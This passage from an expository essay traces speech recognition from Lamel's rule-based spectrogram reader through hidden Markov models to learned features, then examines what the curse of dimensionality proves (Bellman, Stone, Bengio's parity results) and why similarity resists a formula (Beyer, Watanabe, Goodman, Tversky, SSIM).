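| Second formant falls steeply into the stop | Labial +0.8, alveolar +0.2, velar −0.5 | Labial 2.1, alveolar 0.2, velar −0.5 |
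| Second formant stays flat in the next vowel | Labial −0.5 | Labial 1.6 |
| Third formant falls into the stop | Labial +0.5 | Labial 2.1 |
| Lower edge of the breath noise falls towards the stop | Labial +0.5 | Labial 2.6 |

A voiceless labial stop is a /p/, and the runner-up was /t/. Small random changes to the scores had no significant effect, but the distinction between strong and weak evidence did matter. In a test on 100 stops with an earlier set of rules, giving every piece of evidence the same weight raised the error rate from 15% to 27%.

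Lamel chose 94 stops that every listener had heard correctly and every reader had read correctly, and the program's first choice was right for 88% of them. People scored 100% on this set by definition, so comparing the program's 88% with the readers' 73% to 82% would be misleading. On 80 other stops that at least one person had got wrong, the program made 23 errors, an accuracy of about 71%.

The program also relied on a person to look at the spectrogram and answer questions such as "Is F2 falling into the stop?", where F2 is the second formant. Lamel also told the program where the stop came in its syllable and, where relevant, whether the sound before it was /s/ or /z/. When people unfamiliar with the program answered the questions for 24 of the easier stops, its accuracy was still 88%. So the rules could work with other people's descriptions of a spectrogram, but the test did not show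 whether a computer could produce those descriptions.

That gap was serious because, according to Lamel, tracking formants automatically was still an unsolved problem, even though people could often see which way a formant was moving. Three years later Zue also complained that formant trackers were least reliable where rapid movements carried the most information about consonants, and that giving a formant the wrong number could lead to a completely wrong answer. A rule such as "if the second formant falls, favour labial" is short only because it leaves out how to find the second formant.

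Lamel found the readers' knowledge much harder to write down than she had expected. She concluded that there was "much more happening in our visual system and in our thought processes" than readers express, even when asked to explain their reasoning. For instance, a reader might say that the formants suggested an alveolar stop but the burst looked so convincingly velar that the formants could be ignored. Lamel could have written a rule for ignoring formants, but she did not know when it should apply, so her program kept counting both pieces of evidence.

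This conclusion comes from building one system, although Lamel was well placed to notice the problem. She read spectrograms herself, recorded some group reading sessions and discussed each reader's errors with that reader. The program's errors may have had other causes, such as missing rules that an expert could have supplied if asked about the right example. An earlier program that she built with Zue points to this possibility. It scored 88% on the 100 stops used to adjust it, close to the experts' 90%, but 84% on 100 new stops, where the experts scored 92%.

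Larger projects ran into similar difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Speech Recognition* (Rhody and Biles, 1990) describes a five-year project, funded by the US Air Force, to build an automatic spectrogram reader. The system was designed to measure features of the sound, then divide it into vowel-like sounds, strong and weak hissing sounds, and silence. Later stages proposed phonemes, words and finally meanings. Each stage had to cope with mistakes from the one before, so the word stage had to handle missing and extra phonemes. Although the project set out to capture expert knowledge, its researchers also tested neural networks and statistical methods. They left a system of commercial quality for future work.

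### Hidden Markov models

At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group had been working since the early 1970s on a method that did not require anyone to explain how to recognise a /p/. They treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given the measured sounds *A*, the system looks for the sequence of words *W* that maximises

$$P(A\mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce the measured sounds, which the system computes with a hidden Markov model. The second is the probability that someone would say those words, which the system estimates from counts of word sequences in text.

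Such a model represents a phoneme as a short chain of states, perhaps one each for its beginning, middle and end. In each time slice, the model stays in its current state or moves to the next, with certain probabilities. Each state also has a probability distribution over the measurements it can produce. The states are "hidden" because a recording doesn't show which state produced each measurement.

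The chain allows for differences in speaking speed. If a state has a 0.8 probability of continuing into the next 10-millisecond slice, it lasts five slices, or 50 milliseconds, on average, but it can also last two slices or ten. When a speaker draws out a vowel, the model stays in the same state for longer.

Training starts with rough guesses for all the probabilities. For each slice of a recording whose words are known, the program calculates how likely each state is to have produced it. It then refits each state's distribution to the slices, giving more weight to those the state is more likely to have produced, and repeats. Each round makes the training recordings at least as probable under the model as before. Nobody has to mark where a /t/ ends or decide whether a delay of 31 milliseconds is short. Lamel chose her boundaries for such categories by looking at histograms of a training sample,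 while the program fits all of a Markov model's distributions at once.

Zue reports that hidden Markov models gained wide acceptance only in the second half of the 1980s. By about 1990 they produced most of the best results. In a shared US test with a 1,000-word vocabulary, Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX system recognised continuous speech from people it had not been trained on, with a word error rate of 4.5%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The best error rate for strings of digits spoken over the telephone by unfamiliar speakers was 1.4%. A decade earlier, the best systems had an error rate of 2% on single digits spoken by known speakers and recorded in good conditions.

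The change of method accounts for only part of the improvement. Zue also mentions large public collections of recordings, common testing procedures, and faster computers. Rule-based systems could have used these too, but would probably have benefited less, because a person has to study new examples before changing a rule, while a Markov model can be retrained on them automatically.

People also kept designing the features by hand, as they did in vision, where detectors made a learned final decision from hand-designed gradients. A typical recogniser measured the energy in a few dozen frequency bands about 100 times a second. The bands were narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, like those of human hearing. The recogniser then took the logarithms of these energies and compressed them into about 13 numbers, known as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Including the coefficients' rates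 of change, and how fast those rates were changing, gave 39 numbers per measurement, or about 3,900 for one second of sound.

Some phonetic knowledge also helped the statistical systems. Neighbouring sounds change how a phoneme sounds, so researchers gave each phoneme a separate model for each pair of neighbours, which Zue says roughly halved the word error rate. But 40 phonemes give 40<sup>3</sup> = 64,000 combinations, many of which rarely or never occur in the training recordings. Later systems grouped similar combinations using questions from phoneticians, such as whether the preceding sound was a nasal, and used the recordings to select the useful questions.

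At ATR, a Japanese research laboratory, Komori used rules from spectrogram reading to locate consonants and a neural network to identify them, which experts found harder to put into rules. In Zue's group, people chose a type of measurement, such as the average frequency of a vowel's energy, and a computer then searched for the frequency range that best separated front vowels from back vowels in a large set of recordings.

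### Learned audio features

Around 2012, neural networks replaced the probability distributions inside hidden Markov models. The network took several neighbouring slices of audio as input and estimated how likely each state was. In a paper that year, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported results on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. With the same 309 hours of training speech, replacing the older distributions with a network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

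These networks still used hand-designed features, but researchers gradually began removing them. They first dropped the final compression into cepstral coefficients, because networks often did better with the energies in the frequency bands. In 2015 Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a network directly on the sound wave, using over 2,000 hours of speech. It learned its own filters and matched the accuracy of a similar network that used hand-designed bands.

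In 2020, Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook introduced wav2vec 2.0, a system that learned most of its features from recordings without transcripts. Its first layers take in the raw wave, which has 16,000 numbers per second, and produce one list of features for every 320 numbers, or 20 milliseconds. During training, the program hides some of these lists, and the network has to use the surrounding speech to pick the right content for each gap from several alternatives. After this training, the network needs comparatively few transcribed recordings to learn which features go with which letters.

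Progress is easiest to follow on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings in use since 2015. It has a "clean" test set and a harder one called "other". The best system published with it, a neural network combined with a hidden Markov model, had word error rates of 5.5% on "clean" and 14.0% on "other". In 2020, the best version of wav2vec 2.0 reduced these to 1.8% and 3.3%. Canary-Qwen, which the chip company NVIDIA released in July 2025, had rates of 1.6% and 3.1%. Audiobooks leave so little room for improvement that the small gain since 2020 is a poor measure of progress on harder speech. Canary-Qwen still gets about one word in ten wrong on recordings of meetings.

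Canary-Qwen and Whisper are end-to-end systems, in which one trained network converts sound into text without a pronunciation dictionary or separate phoneme models. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and released it in 2022. Both systems still start from a spectrogram with frequency bands modelled on human hearing, but the networks learn what to look for in it, so people don't have to supply details such as whether the second formant is falling.

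## What the curse of dimensionality proves

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, before most hand-written vision and speech systems existed. He used it to describe a shortage of computer memory. Statisticians later used it for a shortage of examples, which is what people usually mean when they cite the curse to explain why hand-written rules failed.

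### Bellman's grid

Bellman worked on dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions. To steer a rocket, for example, a program calculates the best result still achievable from every combination of height, speed and fuel, then uses these values to choose each action. *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959) describes the usual way of storing such values. The programmer divides each of *N* quantities into *M* levels and records one value for each of the *M<sup>N</sup>* combinations. With three quantities and 100 levels for each, the table has a million entries, more than the fast memory of the time could hold.

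The same count applies to any table over continuous inputs. Dividing each of *d* inputs into ten levels gives 10<sup>*d*</sup> cells, which is 100 for two inputs, 1,000 for three and 10<sup>784</sup> for the 784 brightness values of a small digit image. A million examples could fill every cell when *d* is 6, but would leave at least 99.99% of the cells empty when *d* is 10.

Bellman replaced the table with a formula. He and Dreyfus approximated the function by a weighted sum of polynomials and stored only the weights. For five quantities, this reduced ten billion table entries to 252 weights with polynomials up to degree five, or 3,003 with polynomials up to degree ten. They said the method traded "additional computing time, which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". In a test with a single quantity, the formula agreed with the table to within 0.015, on values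 of up to about 8.7. In *Polynomial approximation*, Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin (1963) applied the technique to resource allocation problems.

The saving depends on the function having few turns. A low-degree polynomial with a few hundred weights has few turns itself, so it cannot reproduce a function that rises and falls many times along every axis.

### How many examples a smoother needs

A learning program starts from examples rather than a formula. One simple way to use them is a kernel smoother, which estimates the value at a new point by averaging the values of stored examples, with more weight on nearby ones. The value might be the probability that a reader would call an image a 7. A width σ controls how quickly an example's weight falls with distance.

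Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, give the expected squared error for a wide class of kernel smoothers as

$$\text{expected error}=\frac{C_1}{n\sigma^d}+C_2\sigma^4,$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of dimensions, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants. The number of examples within reach of a point is roughly proportional to *n*σ<sup>*d*</sup>. If σ is small, the smoother averages only a few noisy values, and the *C*<sub>1</sub> term is large. If σ is large, it averages over places where the true value differs, and the *C*<sub>2</sub> term is large. The best compromise makes σ proportional to *n*<sup>−1/(4+*d*)</sup>. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the error falls as

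$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

If a task in one dimension needs *n*<sub>1</sub> examples to reach a certain error, reaching the same error in *d* dimensions takes about *n*<sub>1</sub><sup>(4+*d*)/5</sup> examples. We get this by setting *n*<sup>−4/(4+*d*)</sup> equal to *n*<sub>1</sub><sup>−4/5</sup> and solving for *n*. For *n*<sub>1</sub> = 100, the number of examples grows as follows.

| Dimensions | Examples needed for the same error | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
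|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | about 250 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | about 4,000 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | about 400,000 | 11 times |
| 20 | about 4 billion | 64 times |

The middle column assumes that the constants are the same in every dimension, so it gives only orders of magnitude. The right-hand column does not need this assumption, because it compares errors in the same dimension. In 784 dimensions, halving the error would take about 2 × 10<sup>59</sup> times as many examples. The nearest-neighbour method has the same difficulty. In 20 dimensions, the part of its error that more examples can remove falls roughly as *n*<sup>−1/10</sup>, so halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

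In high dimensions, a neighbourhood that contains enough examples is no longer small. If examples are spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds a share *p* of them has sides of length *p*<sup>1/*d*</sup>. To hold 1% of the examples, it needs sides of 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.994 in 784, the number of pixels in each digit image. A smoother that averages the examples in that last cube covers almost the full range of every pixel. Digit images are not spread evenly, though, and if they lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, that dimension determines how large the neighbourhood must be.

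### Stone's lower bound

A cleverer method might be expected to beat the kernel smoother's rate. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that none can if it has to work for every function with a given degree of smoothness. If all we know is that the function has *p* derivatives, the best possible rate for the squared error, under some technical conditions, is

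$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

When *p* = 2, which roughly means that the function's slope changes gradually, this rate is the kernel smoother's *n*<sup>−4/(4+*d*)</sup>. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found the corresponding rate for related estimation problems. *Optimal global rates of convergence* later answered a question from the 1982 paper by showing that the kernel smoother still reaches the best rate when the inputs are unbounded, as long as extreme values are rare enough.

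The usual way to prove such a lower bound is to divide the space into small cells and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether the function has a bump or a dip there. The bumps and dips are small enough to keep the function smooth. Examples from one cell give no information about the coin toss in another, so any method needs data from nearly all the cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with *d*.

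This argument applies to neural networks as much as to kernel smoothers. A method can do better only if it assumes more about the function than that it has two derivatives, and that assumption is true of the task. For example, it could assume that the function is smoother. In 20 dimensions, if the function has ten derivatives and the method makes full use of them, halving the error takes 4 times as many examples instead of 64 times as many.

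The bound describes the worst case, and the worst functions are very unlike a husky detector. A separate coin toss sets the function's value in each cell, so a full description of the function is about as long as the list of tosses. The bound also applies to estimating a number accurately, but a rough estimate can be enough for a classifier, which only has to determine whether the probability of "7" is above or below one half.

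### Counting changes of verdict

In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux ask what happens when a verdict changes often from place to place. They study classifiers of the form

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Each term is a Gaussian, a smooth bump centred on a stored example *x<sub>i</sub>*. The weights α<sub>*i*</sub> may be positive or negative, *b* is a constant called the bias, and the output is "yes" when *f*(*x*) is above zero. Support vector machines, among the most widely studied classifiers in the years before deep learning, take this form with Gaussian kernels. Training determines which examples to keep and their weights.

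A Gaussian centred anywhere in the input space appears as a one-dimensional bump along any straight line through that space, because its distance from the line affects only the bump's height. So *k* Gaussians give at most *k* bumps along the line, and by a theorem Schmitt published in 2002, the sum of *k* such bumps and a constant crosses zero at most 2*k* times. A classifier whose predicted class must change 2*k* times along some line therefore needs at least *k* Gaussians and at least *k* training examples.

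Bengio and colleagues draw a wavy boundary that crosses a straight line 19 times. A classifier of this kind needs at least ten Gaussians to reproduce it, even though a sine formula with a few adjustable numbers describes the same wave. But the theorem covers only exact reproduction. If most of the data lie far from the boundary, the straight line may separate the classes well enough, and two Gaussians can produce that line.

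This theorem does not mention the number of dimensions, but that number matters because a space with more dimensions has room for more changes. Suppose the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, with ten cells along each of *d* axes, giving 10<sup>*d*</sup> regions, each surrounded by regions with the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues prove that certain methods that spread labels from a few labelled examples to unlabelled neighbours cannot produce more regions than there are labelled examples. These methods would need at least 10<sup>*d*</sup> labels for the chessboard. But a person could state the rule in one sentence: the label depends on whether the cell's position numbers add up to an even total.

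Making the Gaussians wider does not help, although each example then covers a larger region. When their width σ is large compared with the spread of the data, the boundary of a typical support vector machine flattens into a plane and can't follow the curves it needs to. With narrower Gaussians, the direction of the boundary at any point depends almost entirely on the few nearest examples. If five neighbours matter and the data vary in 100 independent ways, those neighbours give information about at most five of the 100 directions.

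Bengio and colleagues proved their results for Gaussians, and they conjecture, with a supporting argument, that a similar limit holds for local methods in general. If a method can draw only a simple piece of boundary inside a ball of radius *r*, and the relevant data extend over a region of radius *R* with *d* dimensions, covering the region may take (*R*/*r*)<sup>*d*</sup> balls, each with its own examples. If *R* is twice *r* and *d* = 20, that is about a million balls.

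### Parity on three bits

Bengio and colleagues use parity as a test case. They label an input of *d* zeros and ones +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. The possible inputs are the 2<sup>*d*</sup> corners of a *d*-dimensional cube. They prove that a classifier built from Gaussians of equal width, each centered on a corner, needs at least 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> Gaussians to label every corner correctly, which is half the number of corners.

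For three bits, the even corners are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the odd ones are 001, 010, 100 and 111. The squared distance between two corners is the number of bits in which they differ. If *q* = e<sup>−1/σ²</sup>, a Gaussian with weight 1 contributes 1 at its own corner, *q* at corners one bit away, *q*² at corners two bits away and *q*³ at the corner three bits away.

Four Gaussians solve the problem if each has weight 1 and is centered on a different even corner. An even corner receives 1 from its own Gaussian and *q*² from each of the other three, for a total of 1 + 3*q*². An odd corner has three even corners one bit away and one three bits away, so it receives 3*q* + *q*³. The even total is always larger, by (1 − *q*)³. If *q* is 0.5, the totals are 1.75 and 1.625, and a bias of −1.7 gives +0.05 at every even corner and −0.075 at every odd one.

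Three Gaussians cannot separate the even corners from the odd ones. They leave at least five of the eight corners without a Gaussian, and since there are only four corners of each kind, at least one even corner and one odd corner must be empty. By symmetry, equal Gaussians on all eight corners add up to the same total, (1 + *q*)³, at every corner, so we can replace the bias with equal weights on all eight corners without changing how any corner is classified. The two empty corners then have the same weight.

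But a solution without a bias must have positive weights on even corners and negative weights on odd ones. With one bit, the weights *a* on 0 and *c* on 1 must satisfy *a* + *qc* > 0 and *c* + *qa* < 0. Since *q* is less than 1, *a* must be positive and *c* negative. For more bits, the proof splits the cube into two opposite faces and applies the same reasoning to each pair of corners that differ only in the last bit. The two empty corners would therefore need weights of opposite sign, but they have the same weight, so three Gaussians are not enough.

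The result changes if the Gaussians can be centred anywhere. Bengio and colleagues place *d* + 1 of them at equal intervals along the cube's main diagonal, with weights alternating between +1 and −1. For three bits, the centres are (0, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) and (1, 1, 1). The corners 100, 010 and 001 are all closest to the centre at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where the weight is −1. The corners with two ones are all closest to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), where the weight is +1.

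If σ is about 0.38, each Gaussian falls to a tenth of its height at the next centre, and the total at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is about −0.8. The corner (1, 0, 0) lies off the diagonal, and every Gaussian's contribution is 100 times smaller there, so the total is −0.008, which is small but has the correct sign.

With three bits, both arrangements use four Gaussians. The difference appears only with more bits.

| Bits | Gaussians on corners | Gaussians placed freely |
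|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 512 | 11 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 21 |
| 784 | about 5 × 10<sup>235</sup> | 785 |

To place the Gaussians on the diagonal, someone must already know that parity depends only on the number of ones. A support vector machine cannot use this arrangement because it centres its Gaussians on training examples.

Bengio and colleagues also trained such a machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 possible 15-bit inputs and tested it on 20,000 others. It got 90% of them wrong. For nearly 90% of the test inputs, the nearest training example differed in one bit, and the machine in effect copied that example's label, which was always wrong for the test input. Reversing its answers would have worked in this test but not in general, because with fewer examples or more bits the nearest example is often further away.

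Parity looks artificial because no photograph changes category whenever one pixel changes. Bengio and colleagues reply that a smooth function can have the same pattern. For example, the cosine of π times the sum of the inputs is +1 at corners where the sum is even and −1 where it is odd, and it varies smoothly in between. They acknowledge that their exact theorem covers only the corners.

### Many variations and a short description

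The number of Gaussians needed for parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, but a program that computes parity hardly gets longer. So Bengio and colleagues argue that the number of variations in a function matters more than the dimension of its input. Bengio and LeCun add that a function of one variable can be hard to learn if it varies a lot, while many functions of high-dimensional inputs are smooth enough for local methods to learn well.

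A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a learner that prefers functions with short programs in the language C. Such a learner would learn parity or a rapidly oscillating sine wave from few examples, although both vary too much for a method that relies only on smoothness.

A standard calculation shows how few examples a learner would need. Suppose some program of at most 1,000 bits labels every input correctly. There are fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> programs within that limit. A program that mislabels more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of agreeing with *n* random labelled examples. With about 70,000 examples, there is less than a 1% chance that even one such program agrees with them all. The learner can therefore pick any program within the limit that fits the examples and be fairly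 sure that it is at least 99% accurate. The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of pixels, but the learner still has to search up to 2<sup>1001</sup> candidates for a program that fits. Bengio and colleagues use this learner to show that a function can vary a great deal and still be learnable without detailed knowledge of the task, but they do not propose building it.

The form of a rule also affects its length. Suppose each entry in a rule book lists conditions on individual pixels and gives the answer "even". To compute parity, each entry must mention every pixel, because an entry that left one out would cover both an even image and an odd one. The book therefore needs 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> entries for *N* pixels. A program that flips a switch at each black pixel doesn't need all these entries, because it stores an intermediate result.

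Bengio and LeCun make the same point about adding two binary numbers, which is easy if you carry from column to column but can take an enormous number of entries if you don't. In decimal arithmetic, there are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, and children can add any of them once they learn 100 one-digit sums and how to carry.

### Whether the curse explains the failure of rule writing

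Bellman's count is about storing values, and the later theorems are about learning from examples. None of them limits what a person can achieve by writing a program, so without further assumptions they don't support the common claim that the curse made it impossible to write rules for images. The curse also affects some methods that learn from examples, such as nearest-neighbour methods and Gaussian support vector machines, so it can't by itself explain why learned systems overtook hand-written ones.

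The leading hand-written systems also did not try to list whole images or recordings. The number of possible inputs did not cause the problems with Waltz's program, which needed clean line drawings, or with Lamel's, which needed formant measurements that no program could supply reliably.

The curse is a better explanation where rule writers had to add a separate rule for every combination of circumstances. A husky may be in shade or sunlight, facing the camera or turned away, whole or half hidden by a fence. Twenty such yes-or-no circumstances give more than a million combinations. Speech researchers faced a smaller version with the 64,000 combinations of a phoneme and its two neighbours. But the number of combinations matters only if the circumstances interact too strongly for anyone to deal with them separately. Dalal and Triggs needed no list of lighting levels, because one division made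 their features almost independent of the overall strength of the light.

Bengio and LeCun criticise hand-designed features mainly because they take a lot of work to design for each new task, though they accept that such features often give quick results with little labelled data. That work grows with the number of tasks, and it would be a serious obstacle even if images had very few pixels.

The curse implies that nobody could have written rules for recognising huskies only if we also assume that either no program short enough for people to write can do it, or such a program exists but people cannot find it. Decades of failed attempts are some evidence for this assumption, but they do not show which half of it is true. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest shows that a program of manageable size can recognise many kinds of object, though with errors. Its 60 million parameters take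 up about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, as much as roughly 40 million words of plain text. That is far too long for anyone to write by hand, but it is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that does equally well. Nobody has shown how much shorter that program could be, and no general procedure can calculate its length.

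## Why similarity is hard to write down as a formula

With a formula for how alike two images are, the nearest-neighbour method could label new photographs without anyone having to write a program for "husky". But plain pixel distance fails even when an image of a 7 is shifted, and with enough pixels it can also stop distinguishing near images from far ones.

### Nearly equal distances

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, start with a fixed number of random stored points and a new point, the query, chosen independently of them. Let *D* be the distance from the query to a stored point in *d* dimensions. Suppose that, for some constant *p* > 0,

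$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D^{p}}{\mathbb{E}[D^{p}]}\right)\to 0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty .$$

Then, for every ε > 0,

$$P\left[D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\right]\to 1 .$$

The condition means that the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average. If it holds, then with enough dimensions the farthest stored point is almost certainly at most, say, 1% farther away than the nearest. To prove this, Beyer and colleagues show that *D<sup>p</sup>* divided by its mean gets close to 1 for each stored point. Because the number of points is fixed, it gets close to 1 for all of them at once, so the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest also tends to 1.

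Points drawn uniformly from a unit cube, with each coordinate an independent random number between 0 and 1, meet the condition. In a single coordinate, the squared difference between two random points has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of *d* such squared differences, so its mean is *d*/6 and its variance is 7*d*/180. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives 1.4/*d*, which tends to zero as *d* grows.

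The standard deviation of the squared distance is therefore about 1.18/√*d* of its mean. Taking a square root halves small relative changes, so the distance has a relative spread of about 0.59/√*d*, which is 19% in ten dimensions and 2% in 784. The absolute spread stays at about 0.24 while the average distance grows from 1.3 to 11.4.

The nearest of many points can still be somewhat closer than average. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 1.97, while the average distance between points is 2.87. In 784 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 points would be only about 7% or 8% closer than the average one. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points and found that in one dimension the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest,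 but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

### Clusters, correlations and noise

Photographs are not like random points in a cube. Beyer and colleagues warn against concluding that nearest neighbours are never meaningful in high dimensions. When they generated points on a flat plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, prove a converse of the theorem and apply it to data in which hidden quantities affect many measurements. Photographs are similar in that one object or lamp affects many pixels, so the brightness of neighbouring pixels is correlated.

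Distance can also remain useful when the data form clusters. Suppose two categories have centres that differ by one standard deviation in every coordinate, with independent, normally distributed variation around each centre. A point is then about 22% farther, on average, from members of the other category than from members of its own, however many dimensions there are. In ten dimensions, the distances to members of the same category also vary by about 22%, so the two sets of distances overlap a lot. In 784 dimensions they vary by only 2.5%, and the two sets hardly overlap. A point's nearest neighbour therefore almost always belongs to the same category, even though it may be only slightly closer than that category's other members.

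This depends on how many coordinates carry information about the category. If the centres differ in only 10 of the 784, the gap shrinks from 22% to 0.3%, and random variation hides it. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives conditions under which such noise makes a point's true nearest neighbour look closer than its true farthest one only about half the time.

Experience with real data supports the more optimistic view. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, whereas they would be reduced to guessing if distances fully concentrated. Learned features work even better. The largest version of DINOv2, a network that Meta trained without labels and released in 2023, turns a photograph into 1,536 numbers. A vote among the nearest stored photographs in this space picks the right one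 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories about 83% of the time. The space has nearly twice as many dimensions as a small digit image, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain why pixel distance is a poor measure, and what the numbers describe matters more.

### Two swans and a duckling

Choosing what to compare is a problem even with three objects. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every predicate counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He called this the ugly duckling theorem. A predicate here is anything that is true or false of each object, and two predicates true of exactly the same objects count as one.

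With objects A, B and C, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 predicates. One is true of nothing, three are true of a single object, three are true of two objects, and one is true of all three. A and B share exactly two of them, the one true of only A and B and the one true of all three. The other two pairs also share two each. For *n* objects, a predicate that two of them share may be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> predicates.

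Which predicates count as simple depends on which ones we start with, so we can't just dismiss most of these as contrived and count only simple ones such as "white". Suppose the first swan is on the left of a pond, and the second swan and a grey duckling are on the right.

| | White | On the right | White on the right, or grey on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First swan | Yes | No | No |
| Second swan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
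| Duckling | No | Yes | No |

In the first two columns, the swans agree on one predicate, and the first swan and the duckling agree on none. In the last two columns, the swans agree on none, while each swan agrees with the duckling on one. Someone who started with the last two columns would have to define "white" as "both of these or neither", so "white" would look as artificial to them as the third predicate does to us. There is no logical reason to prefer either starting point.

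Similarity can still be calculated under the ugly duckling theorem, but any useful measure has to give some predicates more weight than others, and the theorem does not supply the weights. Simard and colleagues chose them by hand when they designed a distance between images of digits that does not count small shifts and rotations as differences.

### Goodman's glasses and Tversky's countries

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related argument in a 1972 essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until we say in what respect. Once we do, the word "similar" adds little, because "similar in that both are red" just means that both are red.

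In one of his examples, two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red liquid. The two clear ones look most alike, but if one contains water, the other hydrochloric acid and the red one dyed water, a thirsty person should group the red one with the clear water. A formula that uses only colour would miss this, and so would any fixed formula meant to serve every purpose.

Psychologists can reply that people do settle on respects, often without being told which to use, and that experiments can find out which ones. In 1977 Amos Tversky proposed a model for this. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features of objects *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

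$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A).$$

The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features increase similarity, and features belonging to only one object reduce it.

In the model, *a* can be more similar to *b* than *b* is to *a*. Suppose North Korea and China share five features, North Korea has two others and China has ten others, all equally prominent. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 5 − 0.2 = −0.2. Tversky asked 69 people which phrasing they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. In a separate test, people gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce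 this asymmetry.

Tversky also found that people's similarity judgments depend on the other options. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% of people picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. He argued that the change made people group the countries differently and so pay attention to different features.

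This second finding is weaker than it looks. Ellen Evers and Daniël Lakens repeated Tversky's context studies in 2014 and found an average effect of about five percentage points. Some of Sweden's votes may have gone to Norway, which resembles it. When Evers and Lakens removed this kind of substitution, they found no sign of a remaining effect.

Even if Tversky's model is right, it starts from features that someone has already listed. His formula can compare a husky with a wolf once we know that both have pointed ears, but it provides no way to find an ear in a photograph. Lamel's rule about a falling formant has the same gap.

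### Hand-designed and learned measures

Engineers need a measure that starts from pixels, for example to check whether compression has visibly damaged a picture. SSIM, the structural similarity index that Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, is probably the best-known hand-designed alternative to pixel distance. It compares small windows at the same position in two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

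Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance of the brightness, σ<sub>*xy*</sub> measures whether the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Doubling the contrast of one of them without changing its average brightness lowers the score to about 0.8.

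SSIM handles movement poorly. If a window contains black and white stripes one pixel wide, sliding them sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and vice versa. SSIM then falls to nearly −1, its lowest possible value, although the pattern looks the same to a person.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues tested such measures against human choices. They showed people a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. The alterations included blur, noise, warping, compression and errors made by real image-processing programs. Small patches rarely show whole objects, so people have less room to disagree about which kind of similarity counts. Five people judged each test example, and a measure's score was the proportion of them whose choice it matched.

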